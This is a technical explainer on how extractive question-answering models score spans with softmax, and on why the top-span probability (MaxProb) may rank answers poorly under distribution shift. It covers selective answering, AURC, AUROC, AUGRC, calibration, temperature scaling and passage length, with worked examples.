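# Why softmax confidence stops ranking answers correctly in extractive question answering under distribution shift

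## How an extractive model picks an answer and scores it

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by selecting a continuous stretch of words, called a *span*, from a passage supplied with the question. The model also outputs a probability for the span. Engineers commonly treat this probability as a measure of confidence, so the system shows the answer when the probability is high and withholds it when the probability is low. This works well enough on text that resembles the model's training data, where answers with higher probabilities are more often right. That relationship weakens on other kinds of text, and it can almost disappear on passages altered to mislead the model.

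In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) illustrate the task with a passage on meteorology. It defines precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity", then lists its main forms. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". To answer, a reader has to find the right clause and work out that "under" introduces a cause here, not a location.

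The model can choose any span in the passage as its answer, and a passage of *n* words has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 spans. A passage of 137 words, a typical length for this dataset, has about 9,450.

### From word scores to a span probability

The usual design scores positions instead of whole spans. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set out the version that most later experiments follow. BERT is a neural network that researchers at Google first trained to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, and then trained further on particular tasks. For question answering, the network reads the question and the passage as one sequence. For each word *i* of the passage it produces a vector $T_i$, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of the model, and this vector depends on the question and on the rest of the passage as well as on the word itself. (Strictly, the units are tokens,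 which may be whole words or pieces of words.)

The question-answering version adds only two vectors, *S* for "start" and *E* for "end". The dot product of *S* with $T_i$ gives word *i* a start score, $a_i = S \cdot T_i$, and the dot product of *E* with $T_j$ gives word *j* an end score, $b_j = E \cdot T_j$. These raw scores, or *logits*, can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials over the passage.

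$$p_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_k \exp(a_k)} \qquad p_{\text{end}}(j) = \frac{\exp(b_j)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k)}$$

The probability of the span from word *i* to word *j* is the product of the two:

$$p(i,j) = p_{\text{start}}(i) \times p_{\text{end}}(j)$$

Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, pick the span with the largest product of start and end probabilities. Devlin and colleagues pick the span with the largest sum $a_i + b_j$, provided the end does not come before the start. Both rules pick the same span from those permitted in a single passage, because the softmax denominators are the same for every span.

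For example, suppose only the last three words of the definition, "falls", "under" and "gravity", have scores high enough to matter, with start scores of 1, 2 and 5 and end scores of 0, 1 and 5. Softmax gives "gravity" a start probability of 0.94 and an end probability of 0.98, so the span "gravity" gets about 0.91. The runner-up, "under gravity", gets about 0.05.

The start probabilities add up to one over the passage even if no word in it is a good place to start, and so do the end probabilities even if no word is a good place to end. Multiplying a start probability by an end probability also treats the two choices as independent. Suppose a passage has two equally plausible one-word answers, each with a start probability of 0.5 and an end probability of 0.5. Each answer then gets a probability of 0.25, not the 0.5 expected of a toss-up between two candidates, because the other half is split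 equally between the long span from the first candidate to the second and an impossible span that ends before it starts.

### MaxProb, and other quantities with the same name

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the winning span. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the general method in 2016 as a baseline for classifiers of all kinds, and it goes by the name *MaxProb*, for maximum softmax probability. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, write it for question answering as

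$$c_{\text{MaxProb}}(x) = \max_{y \in Y(x)} f(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is the passage with its question, *Y*(*x*) is the set of all spans in the passage, and *f* is the model's probability for a span.

Papers compute this score in different ways. *Representations for Question Answering from Documents with Tables and Text* (2021) adds the logarithms of the start and end probabilities. This ranks answers in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, also report a baseline called MaxProb, but they compute it by adding the start and end logits, before any softmax. *When to Read Documents or QA History* (2023) describes this sum as the form used in earlier work on extractive question answering.

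The sum of logits can rank answers to different questions differently than softmax probability does. A high-scoring span elsewhere in the passage enlarges the softmax denominator and so lowers the top span's probability, but it doesn't change the top span's logits. Scale is also a problem, as Clark and Gardner (2017) point out in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*. Adding 10 to every start score in a passage leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises each span's summed score by 10. Training through a softmax doesn't constrain that constant, so it may vary from one passage to the next.

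*Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) uses another variant, in a system that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and then extracts an answer. The system keeps a shortlist of spans, such as the ten best from the top passage, and applies softmax only to the summed scores of those spans, so spans outside the shortlist get no probability. Because papers compute MaxProb differently, a result from one does not necessarily carry over to another. From here on, MaxProb means the softmax probability of the top span unless the text says otherwise.

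### Training and grading

The training data consist of passages and questions with the correct span marked. If the marked answer runs from position *i*\* to position *j*\*, training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{start}}(i^*) - \log p_{\text{end}}(j^*)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the marked span. In the example above, a probability of 0.91 on "gravity" gives a loss of 0.09, while a probability of 0.05 would give 3.0. The loss for each question involves only the positions in that question's own passage. Ranking answers requires comparing them across questions, but the loss has no term for that comparison. Training can still produce a good ranking, but only as a by-product.

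Most models in this literature were trained on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar and colleagues showed paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles to paid crowdworkers, who wrote up to five questions on each paragraph in their own words and highlighted the answers. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. Other workers marked at least two additional answers for each question in the development and test sets, because people often disagree about where an answer begins and ends.

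Two measures grade a model's answer against these references, and both ignore punctuation and articles. *Exact match* counts an answer as right only if it is identical to one of the references. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer). Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the model returns "movement of the monsoon trough". Rajpurkar and colleagues cite these two phrasings as a typical disagreement between human annotators. The exact match score is 0. Without the article, the model's answer has four words, two of which are in the reference, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If there are several references, the best score counts.

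By these measures, readers do well on questions from the dataset they were trained on. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, scored 80.8% exact match and 88.5% F1 on SQuAD's development set. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) reports 85.5% exact match and 92.2% F1 for a reader built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with an improved training recipe.

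### The test data, and two kinds of shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers usually study it by training on SQuAD and testing on another dataset. Fisch and colleagues made this easy by converting 18 datasets to a common format, in which every answer is a span of the passage. Experiments on confidence repeatedly use six of these datasets. The lengths below are averages in tokens, calculated with long passages cut off at 800.

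| Dataset | Passages | Who asked the questions | Question length | Passage length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia paragraphs | Crowdworkers with the paragraph in front of them | 11 | 137 |
| NewsQA | CNN news articles | Crowdworkers who saw only the headline and a summary | 8 | 599 |
| TriviaQA | Web text from a Bing search | Writers for trivia and quiz-league websites | 16 | 784 |
| SearchQA | Snippets from a Google search | Writers for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 17 | 749 |
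| HotpotQA | Two linked Wikipedia paragraphs | Crowdworkers whose questions had to combine facts from both | 22 | 232 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia passages | Google users looking something up | 9 | 153 |

Kamath (2020) notes in *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering* that SearchQA phrases its questions as statements, as the quiz show does, and that Natural Questions includes lists and tables among its passages. An average TriviaQA passage contains more than 300,000 possible spans, compared with about 9,450 for SQuAD, and exceeds the 512 tokens that BERT can read at once. Fisch and colleagues therefore slide a window along the passage, run the model at each position, and keep the span with the highest logit overall. This method assumes that raw scores are comparable between pieces of text, which Clark and Gardner call a gamble.

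These shifts are natural, in that other people wrote other questions about other texts, and nobody was trying to fool the model. Researchers can also alter familiar data on purpose. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang took SQuAD examples and added a distractor sentence to each passage. The distractor resembles the question but does not answer it, so the original answer stays correct, and the rest of the input is ordinary SQuAD. A system might distinguish a news article from an encyclopedia passage because the article is four times as long, but an altered SQuAD passage offers far fewer such signs.

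The two kinds of shift reduce accuracy by similar amounts. Ye and Durrett's reader fell from 92.2% F1 on SQuAD to 68.0% on altered passages, 66.3% on HotpotQA and 62.1% on TriviaQA. The two kinds of shift can still affect the order of the answers differently, so they need separate treatment. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) also report in-domain, out-of-domain and adversarial results separately in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*.

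### Answering only some of the questions

Extractive models all make some mistakes on unfamiliar text, so a system should decline to answer some questions. *Selective answering* is the simplest way to do this. The system computes a confidence *c* for its best answer, shows the answer if *c* is at least a threshold *γ*, and abstains otherwise. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those questions. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and is meant to raise selective accuracy.

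Whether a confidence threshold helps depends on how confidence orders the answers. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right. If all 60 right answers have higher confidence than the 40 wrong ones, some threshold lets the system answer 60 questions without a mistake. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, a system that answers 60 questions will get about 36 right, which is still 60%, and no threshold improves accuracy. If the order is fully inverted, the 40 most confident answers are all wrong, and answering only the most confident questions lowers accuracy. The model's accuracy on the full 100 questions is the same in all three cases. Calibration, meaning whether a confidence of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of being right, doesn't matter here either, because a threshold uses only the order of the answers.

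A system that declined every question that looked unfamiliar would not need a ranking, but it would discard many correct answers. Kamath and colleagues' BERT-base reader, trained on SQuAD, had an exact-match accuracy of about 81% on SQuAD, between 40% and 48% on four of the other datasets, and 18% on SearchQA. Selective answering also differs from spotting unanswerable questions, where the passage does not contain the answer. In selective answering, the answer is in the passage, and the system has to decide whether the model has found it.

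The main direct evidence on how well softmax confidence ranks extractive answers comes from experiments published between 2017 and 2022, most of the later ones on BERT and RoBERTa. Far more capable systems that write their answers freely have since overtaken these models (BERT-base has 110 million parameters), but the scoring method is still in use. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026), a study of extracting names from financial text, scores each extracted span by the probabilities of its tokens, ranks sentences by their least confident span and abstains on the lowest-ranked ones. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) applies MaxProb with a threshold to questions about sound recordings.

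## Ranking answers correctly is different from being calibrated

Researchers usually judge how well a confidence score ranks answers by going through them from most to least confident and recording the running accuracy.

### Coverage curves and the best possible curve

If we sort *N* answers from highest to lowest confidence, the accuracy of the first *k* is the selective accuracy at a coverage of *k*/*N*. Plotting it for every *k* gives the accuracy–coverage curve. The *risk–coverage curve*, which is more common in papers, plots risk (one minus accuracy) instead.

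Suppose a model gives ten answers and seven are correct. If the three errors have the lowest confidence, the five most confident answers are all correct, so accuracy at half coverage is 100%. If the three errors have the highest confidence, only two of the top five are correct, so accuracy at half coverage is 40%. At full coverage, accuracy is 70% in both cases.

No order beats one that puts every error last. Write *a* for the accuracy on all questions and *κ* for coverage. The best possible curve is then

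$$\text{acc}_{\text{best}}(\kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \kappa \le a \\ a/\kappa & \text{if } \kappa > a \end{cases}$$

At 80% coverage, the best possible accuracy in the example is 0.7/0.8 = 87.5%, because seven of the eight answers shown are right. By the same formula, a system that must keep its accuracy at a target *t* above *a* can answer at most a share *a*/*t* of the questions.

The *area under the risk–coverage curve*, or AURC, reduces the whole curve to one number by averaging the risk over all coverage levels:

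$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the share of errors among the *k* most confident answers. A lower AURC is better. In the example, AURC is 0.065 when the errors are ranked last and 0.629 when they are ranked first. A random order gives 0.30 on average, which is the overall error rate.

Kamath and colleagues report these quantities for their SQuAD-trained reader on an equal mix of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions. Ranking by MaxProb gave an AURC of 20.54 percentage points, compared with 9.64 for the best possible order of the same answers. At 80% accuracy, the reader could answer 48.23% of the questions with MaxProb and 74.92% with the best possible order. At 90% accuracy, the figures were 21.07% and 66.59%. The best-possible figures imply an overall accuracy of about 60%, so a random order would have an AURC of about 40. MaxProb therefore closes a little under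 two thirds of the gap between a random order and the best one. This makes it useful, but at 90% accuracy it still lets the reader answer less than a third as many questions as the best order would.

Another common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The ten answers form 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. AUROC is 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence in every pair, 0 if it has the lower confidence in every pair, and 0.5 on average for a random order. A *flat ranking*, in which confident answers are barely more accurate than the rest, has an AUROC close to 0.5. An *inverted ranking*, in which confident answers are less accurate than the rest, usually has an AUROC below 0.5.

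### Calibration can change while the order stays the same

Calibration concerns the confidence values themselves. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *t*, a share *t* of the answers with confidence *t* are right. The standard measure of departure from this is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts the answers into *B* bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there, and averages the differences:

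$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b*.

Suppose a model gives five of the ten answers a confidence of 0.8, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 0.6, and three of those are right. The ECE is zero. Squaring every confidence turns 0.8 into 0.64 and 0.6 into 0.36, which raises the ECE to 0.20 but leaves the order the same. A threshold of 0.7 on the old scores and one of 0.49 on the new scores select the same five answers, 80% of which are right.

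The same holds for any strictly increasing function of the confidence. It keeps the answers in the same order, so the *k* most confident answers are the same ones for every *k*. The coverage curve, AURC and AUROC use confidence only to order the answers, so they don't change either. This requires applying the same function to every answer. A model that is overconfident on one source of data and not on another can misorder answers from a mixture of the two.

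Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good selective answering. If seven of ten answers are right, a model that gave all ten a confidence of 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores couldn't be used to choose among them. If it instead gave each right answer 0.02 and each wrong one 0.01, it would rank the answers perfectly despite being badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.68.

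Calibration is still useful for setting the threshold. If a model is calibrated, showing only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 keeps selective accuracy at 80% or more, and choosing that threshold doesn't require labelled examples. But calibration does not ensure that many answers reach the threshold, and none would in the case where all ten answers have a confidence of 0.7.

Some recalibration methods also make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the observed accuracy of its bin, so all answers in a bin are tied. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that this lowered AUROC and attributed the drop to reducing a continuous score to perhaps ten values.

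Language models trained for calibration provide another example. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested RLCR, which rewards a model for right answers and for stating a confidence that matches the outcome. Averaged over four question-answering datasets, both ECE and AUROC were lower than for the untrained model in all three model families. For the Qwen model, ECE fell from 0.259 to 0.199 and AUROC from 0.788 to 0.703. The untrained models' confidence came from agreement among repeated answers, whereas the RLCR models stated theirs in words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. It does show that a system with lower calibration error can rank answers less well.

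### Temperature scaling can change the order

The most widely used recalibration method, *temperature scaling*, divides every logit by a constant *T* before the softmax. Engineers fit *T* on held-out examples. A value above 1 spreads the probability more evenly and so lowers confidence. The top answer to each question stays the same, but the way the questions rank by confidence can change.

Let $m_j$ be the *margin* of the top candidate over rival *j*, meaning the difference between their logits. The confidence in the top candidate is

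$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j \exp(-m_j/T)}$$

When the top answer has only one competing candidate, its softmax confidence increases with the margin between their scores at every temperature, so temperature scaling cannot change how questions are ranked by confidence. With several competing candidates, confidence depends on how many there are and how far their scores fall below the top score.

Suppose the top answer to question A has one rival at margin 1, and the top answer to question B has twenty rivals at margin 4. At a temperature of 1, their confidences are 0.7311 and 0.7319, so B ranks slightly above A. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.62 and 0.27, so A ranks far above B. The higher temperature shrinks all the margins, and B's twenty distant rivals together gain much more probability than A's single close one.

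Changing the softmax temperature can change how confidence ranks examples, even with only four candidates per example. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes, in which temperatures of 0.3, 1 and 3 rank the images in three different orders. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) makes the same point about the overall size of a network's logits, which can change AUROC by making the softmax sharper or flatter. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports AURC both before and after temperature scaling for this reason.

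It is less clear how often the order changes in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) argues that it changes only for a vanishingly small subset of inputs, because the confidences of two inputs cross at isolated temperatures. But raising the temperature from 1 to 2 swaps every pair whose confidences cross once between those values, even if they were not close at 1. If B's twenty rivals were at margin 4.5, for example, B would rank above A at a temperature of 1, with confidence 0.82 to A's 0.73, and below A at a temperature of 2, with 0.32 to A's 0.62.

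Their experiments do show very little reordering, but mostly on image datasets with 10 to 196 classes. A span model has far more candidates, because multiplying a start probability by an end probability is equivalent to one softmax over all pairs of positions. A SQuAD passage of 137 words has 18,769 pairs. If 10,000 rival spans each scored 12 below the top span, together they would take 6% of the probability at a temperature of 1 and 96% at a temperature of 2. Temperature scaling could therefore reorder extractive answers more than it reorders images, particularly when passages differ in length. Whether it does depends on the model's scores and the fitted temperature.

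Temperature scaling can change the order of answers without improving it. Si and colleagues fitted temperatures on Natural Questions and tested the resulting confidence on that dataset and on SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. ECE fell substantially on all four, although it stayed higher on the three unfamiliar datasets than on Natural Questions. MacroCE, which averages the error separately over right answers (ideal confidence 1) and wrong answers (ideal confidence 0), did not improve significantly. MacroCE depends on the confidence values as well as their order, but the result suggests that temperature scaling did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

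### How much of the shortfall is ranking error

Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between the best possible curve and the actual one the *selective-classification gap*:

$$\Delta(\kappa) = \text{acc}_{\text{best}}(\kappa) - \text{acc}(\kappa)$$

When the three errors are ranked first, the gap at half coverage is 60 percentage points. The average gap over all coverage levels is the excess AURC (E-AURC), which is the AURC minus its best possible value.

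Better ranking usually can't close the whole gap to the best possible curve, because that curve assumes an oracle that knows which answers turned out right. A real confidence score can use only the question, the passage and the model. Suppose five questions each have an 80% chance of a right answer, five have a 60% chance, and nothing in the input distinguishes them any further. The best real score ranks the first group higher and gets an expected accuracy of 80% at half coverage, while the oracle would typically get 100%.

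In question answering, part of this uncertainty comes from the reference answers, since the same span may match one annotator's answer but not another's. Even when the input determines whether an answer is right, matching the oracle would require detecting every mistake the model makes, and detecting a mistake can take the same reading skill the model needed to avoid it.

Rabanser and Papernot's definition of *ranking error* avoids this problem by comparing probabilities instead of outcomes. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that the model's answer to input *x* is right, given everything in the input. Let $A_\kappa$ be the share *κ* of inputs with the highest confidence, and $A^*_\kappa$ the same share with the highest *r*(*x*). The ranking term is

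$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(\kappa) = \mathbb{E}[r(X) \mid X \in A^*_\kappa] - \mathbb{E}[r(X) \mid X \in A_\kappa]$$

This is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong questions. In the example, it is zero if the 80% group comes first and 0.2 if the 60% group does. Adding and subtracting the first expectation splits the gap exactly:

$$\Delta(\kappa) = \left( \text{acc}_{\text{best}}(\kappa) - \mathbb{E}[r(X) \mid X \in A^*_\kappa] \right) + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(\kappa)$$

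The part in brackets is the oracle's advantage, which no reordering can remove. When the 60% group is ranked first, the gap at half coverage is 0.4, of which 0.2 is ranking error and the rest is the oracle's advantage.

The paper also gives an upper bound on the gap, which is the sum of the ranking term and separate terms for noisy labels, limited model capacity, sampling error, and imperfect training and distribution shift. The bound is wrong as printed. For a task with labels 0 and 1, the capacity term is the average difference between the probability that the prediction is right and the probability that the label is 1. When the prediction is 1, the two probabilities are equal, so the term is zero however bad the prediction is, but the term can be large for a correct prediction of 0.

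The bound fails in a simple case. Suppose every input has a 20% chance of label 1, and the model always predicts 1. Its accuracy is 20% at every coverage, while the best possible accuracy at 20% coverage is 100%, so the gap there is 0.8. The capacity and ranking terms are both zero and the noise term is 0.2, so the bound is 0.2 before any allowance for sampling, training or shift. Rabanser's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, defines the capacity term in the same way. This error in the bound doesn't affect the definition of ranking error or the experiments.

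Those experiments measure the whole gap, because the true probability *r*(*x*) is unknown. The main comparison uses CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with three networks of different designs. Rabanser reports the average gap and the ECE for four ways of obtaining confidence:

| Confidence score | Small network: gap | ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
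| MaxProb | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| MaxProb after temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. Accuracy did not affect this comparison, because temperature scaling leaves the predictions unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, reduced the gap slightly more on the same network, even though its calibration error was much higher.

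The ensemble averages the outputs of five separately trained networks and had the smallest gap throughout. But averaging also changes the predictions, which can change accuracy, and the average gap depends on accuracy as well as on order. When many answers are ranked at random, the average gap is −*a* ln *a*, where *a* is accuracy. This is 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.25 at 70%. If the ensemble was more accurate, part of its advantage may have come from that.

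In another test, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, this network became considerably better than MaxProb at predicting mistakes as training went on, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly better than the ensemble's own confidence. Evidently the classifier's features contained information about its mistakes that its softmax confidence did not reflect. Trained calibrators are based on the same idea. The test scored predictions by squared error, so the results reflect calibration as well as ranking.

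The gap also grew under distribution shift. The researchers altered CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, and the average gap rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity. But corruption also makes a classifier less accurate, and lower accuracy can widen the gap without any change in AUROC. Lower accuracy could also have widened the gap in a small test of Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, on multiple-choice questions, where the average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. These results show that selective answering falls further short of the oracle on harder data, but they don't show how much of the shortfall is ranking error.

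### What AURC, AUROC and AUGRC reward

Two orders can have the same AUROC and very different AURCs. The table gives five orders of the ten answers, with position 1 the most confident. The last column gives AUGRC, a newer measure where lower is also better.

| Positions of the three errors | Accuracy at half coverage | AURC | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 | 100% | 0.065 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
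| 5, 7, 8 | 80% | 0.166 | 0.67 | 0.115 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 80% | 0.324 | 0.67 | 0.115 |
| Random (average) | 70% | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 40% | 0.629 | 0.00 | 0.255 |

In the third row, two of the three errors are at the bottom, and the right answer has higher confidence in two thirds of the pairs. Yet the row's AURC is worse than a random order's, because the error at the top counts towards the risk at every coverage level, including those where the system shows only one or two answers.

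Luo and colleagues use a formula for these weights in which an error adds $(H_N - H_{N-r})/N$ to AURC. Here *r* is the error's rank counted from the least confident answer, and $H_n$ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, with $H_0 = 0$. Among ten answers, an error adds 0.293 if it is the most confident answer and 0.010 if it is the least confident.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive and propose AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. Ordinary risk is the share of *shown* answers that are wrong. Generalized risk is the share of *all* questions for which the system shows a wrong answer, so one early error among ten questions counts as 10% and not 100%. Averaged over coverage, this gives

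$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a\,(1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2$$

The first term falls as the order improves, and the sum of both terms falls as accuracy rises. AUGRC is half the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, both are wrong, or one is wrong and has higher confidence than the right one. Moving an error up one place past a right answer raises AUGRC by the same amount anywhere in the order, which is 0.01 with ten answers. The same move raises AURC by 0.1 if the error goes from second place to first, and by 0.011 if it goes from tenth place to ninth.

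The choice of measure affects which methods look best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, one method had the better AURC despite lower accuracy and poorer ranking. The other method made 446 errors, but four of them were ranked among its most confident answers, which raised its risk at low coverage. Those four images were ambiguous or mislabelled. In question answering, a correct span that exact match marks as wrong could have the same effect.

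Luo and colleagues defend AURC's heavier weighting of confident errors because those errors stay in the selected set as the threshold rises. That is a good reason to use AURC for a system that will answer only the questions it is most confident about. For a system that will answer most questions, AUGRC better reflects how many wrong answers users will see.

AUROC ignores accuracy, so it is a poor guide for choosing which system to deploy. A model with 50% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9 has an AUGRC of 0.15, much worse than the 0.011 of a model with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.8. Ignoring accuracy is useful for studying distribution shift, however, because accuracy nearly always falls on unfamiliar data. AURC and AUGRC then get worse even if right answers outrank wrong ones as often as before, while AUROC falls only if they do so less often.

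## What the top softmax probability measures

Papers that rank extractive answers by MaxProb rarely say why the ranking should work. Reconstructed, the argument needs three premises:

1. Scores from different passages are comparable, so a confidence of 0.9 on one passage and 0.7 on another measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A given score means the same accuracy in every source of data.
3. The cues that raise the score are the cues that make an answer right.

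Premise 2 matters most when a system receives a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions, and premise 3 matters most when a passage contains misleading text. Premise 1 is more basic, and we can check part of it with arithmetic.

### Softmax keeps only the differences between scores

Give each candidate span *y* a single score $s_y$, the sum of its start and end logits. As noted earlier, adding the same constant *c* to every score in a passage leaves the probabilities unchanged, because a factor of $e^c$ cancels:

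$$\frac{\exp(s_y + c)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(s_{y'} + c)} = \frac{e^c \exp(s_y)}{e^c \sum_{y'} \exp(s_{y'})} = \frac{\exp(s_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(s_{y'})}$$

MaxProb depends only on how far the top span's score exceeds those of the other spans in the same passage. It discards the overall level of the scores, which might have indicated how strong the evidence was.

Suppose the candidate spans in passage A score 9, 8 and 2, and those in passage B score 3, 0 and 0. MaxProb, the top softmax probability, is 0.73 for A and 0.91 for B. It is higher for B, even though A's top span scores three times as high, because B's top span leads the next by 3 points and A's leads by only 1.

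Ranking B above A can be right, because if each passage contains exactly one right answer, a strong rival is a good reason for doubt. Suppose also that all spans were equally plausible beforehand and that each score were the logarithm of the evidence for its span (how many times likelier the text would be if that span were the answer than if it were not). Softmax would then give exactly the probability that each span is the right one. The overall level of the scores, which softmax discards, matters when these assumptions fail. MaxProb for B is 0.91 even if all its scores are low because nothing in the passage fits the question, or because the model has never learned from text of that kind.

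Training leaves this level free because the derivatives of the loss with respect to the start scores add up to zero over the passage. The derivative is $p_{\text{start}}(i)$ for an unmarked word and $p_{\text{start}}(i) - 1$ for the marked one, so the loss pushes the marked word's score up and the others down by the same total. The common level can still drift, because all the scores depend on the same network weights.

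In image classification, some researchers use the level through a quantity called the *energy*:

$$E = -\log \sum_y \exp(s_y)$$

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) shows that the logarithm of MaxProb equals the energy plus the top score, so MaxProb, unlike the energy, does not reflect the level of the scores. In one of its examples, a familiar image and an unfamiliar one have confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. In the example above, passages A and B have energies of −9.31 and −3.09, so ranking them by lowest energy first would put A ahead.

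The raw level of the logits, however, depends on more than the evidence in the input. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes receive larger logits than others even when the input offers no more evidence for them, so it subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares MaxProb, the top raw logit and the energy on three image networks and finds that the best choice depends on the network. A span model has no fixed set of classes, so it has no class averages that could correct the level.

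### Longer passages contain more rivals

In the earlier temperature example, a top answer with twenty rivals at margin 4 had a confidence of 0.73. With two hundred rivals at the same margin, its confidence would be 0.21. The top span still leads each rival by the same amount, but the rivals' combined weight in the softmax denominator is ten times as large.

The usual design applies softmax twice, once over start positions and once over end positions. Suppose the best start and the best end each have a logit 7 higher than every other position. In a passage of 137 tokens, the SQuAD average, each has a probability of 0.89, and the span's probability is their product, 0.79. In a passage of 500 tokens, the same lead gives each a probability of 0.69 and the span 0.47.

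Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved the general form of this result. If all scores lie within a fixed range of width *δ*, then with *n* items no item's softmax share can exceed

$$\frac{1}{n}\exp(\delta)$$

at a temperature of 1, so every share shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Their subject was attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the type of network that includes BERT) weighs the words of its input against each other. They trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head put its weight sharply on the right item at those sizes, but the weight spread out as they doubled the size of the set again and again. In Gemma 2B, a Google language model, the scores in an attention head had an average range of 5.69 on an input of about 4,000 tokens. A head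 with that range cannot give any one token more than about 7% of its attention.

The lemma applies to any softmax, including the one over start positions, but how much length matters depends on the margins. If the margins were 15 instead of 7, lengthening the passage from 137 to 500 tokens would lower the span's probability by about 0.0002. Length matters much only when the margins over most of the passage are not much larger than the natural logarithm of its length, which is 4.9 for 137 tokens and 6.2 for 500.

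Lower confidence on longer passages is sometimes justified. Kamath and colleagues note that a longer passage has more candidate answers, some of which may be good. If the extra text makes the question harder, confidence should fall. But if the extra text is irrelevant background, confidence may fall anyway, so that a correct answer from a long news article ranks below a doubtful one from a short encyclopedia paragraph. A model could learn to widen its margins on long passages, but SQuAD gives it few to learn from.

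### Comparing answers from several passages

Some systems search several passages for the answer to one question, then choose between each passage's top span. This choice directly tests whether scores are comparable across passages.

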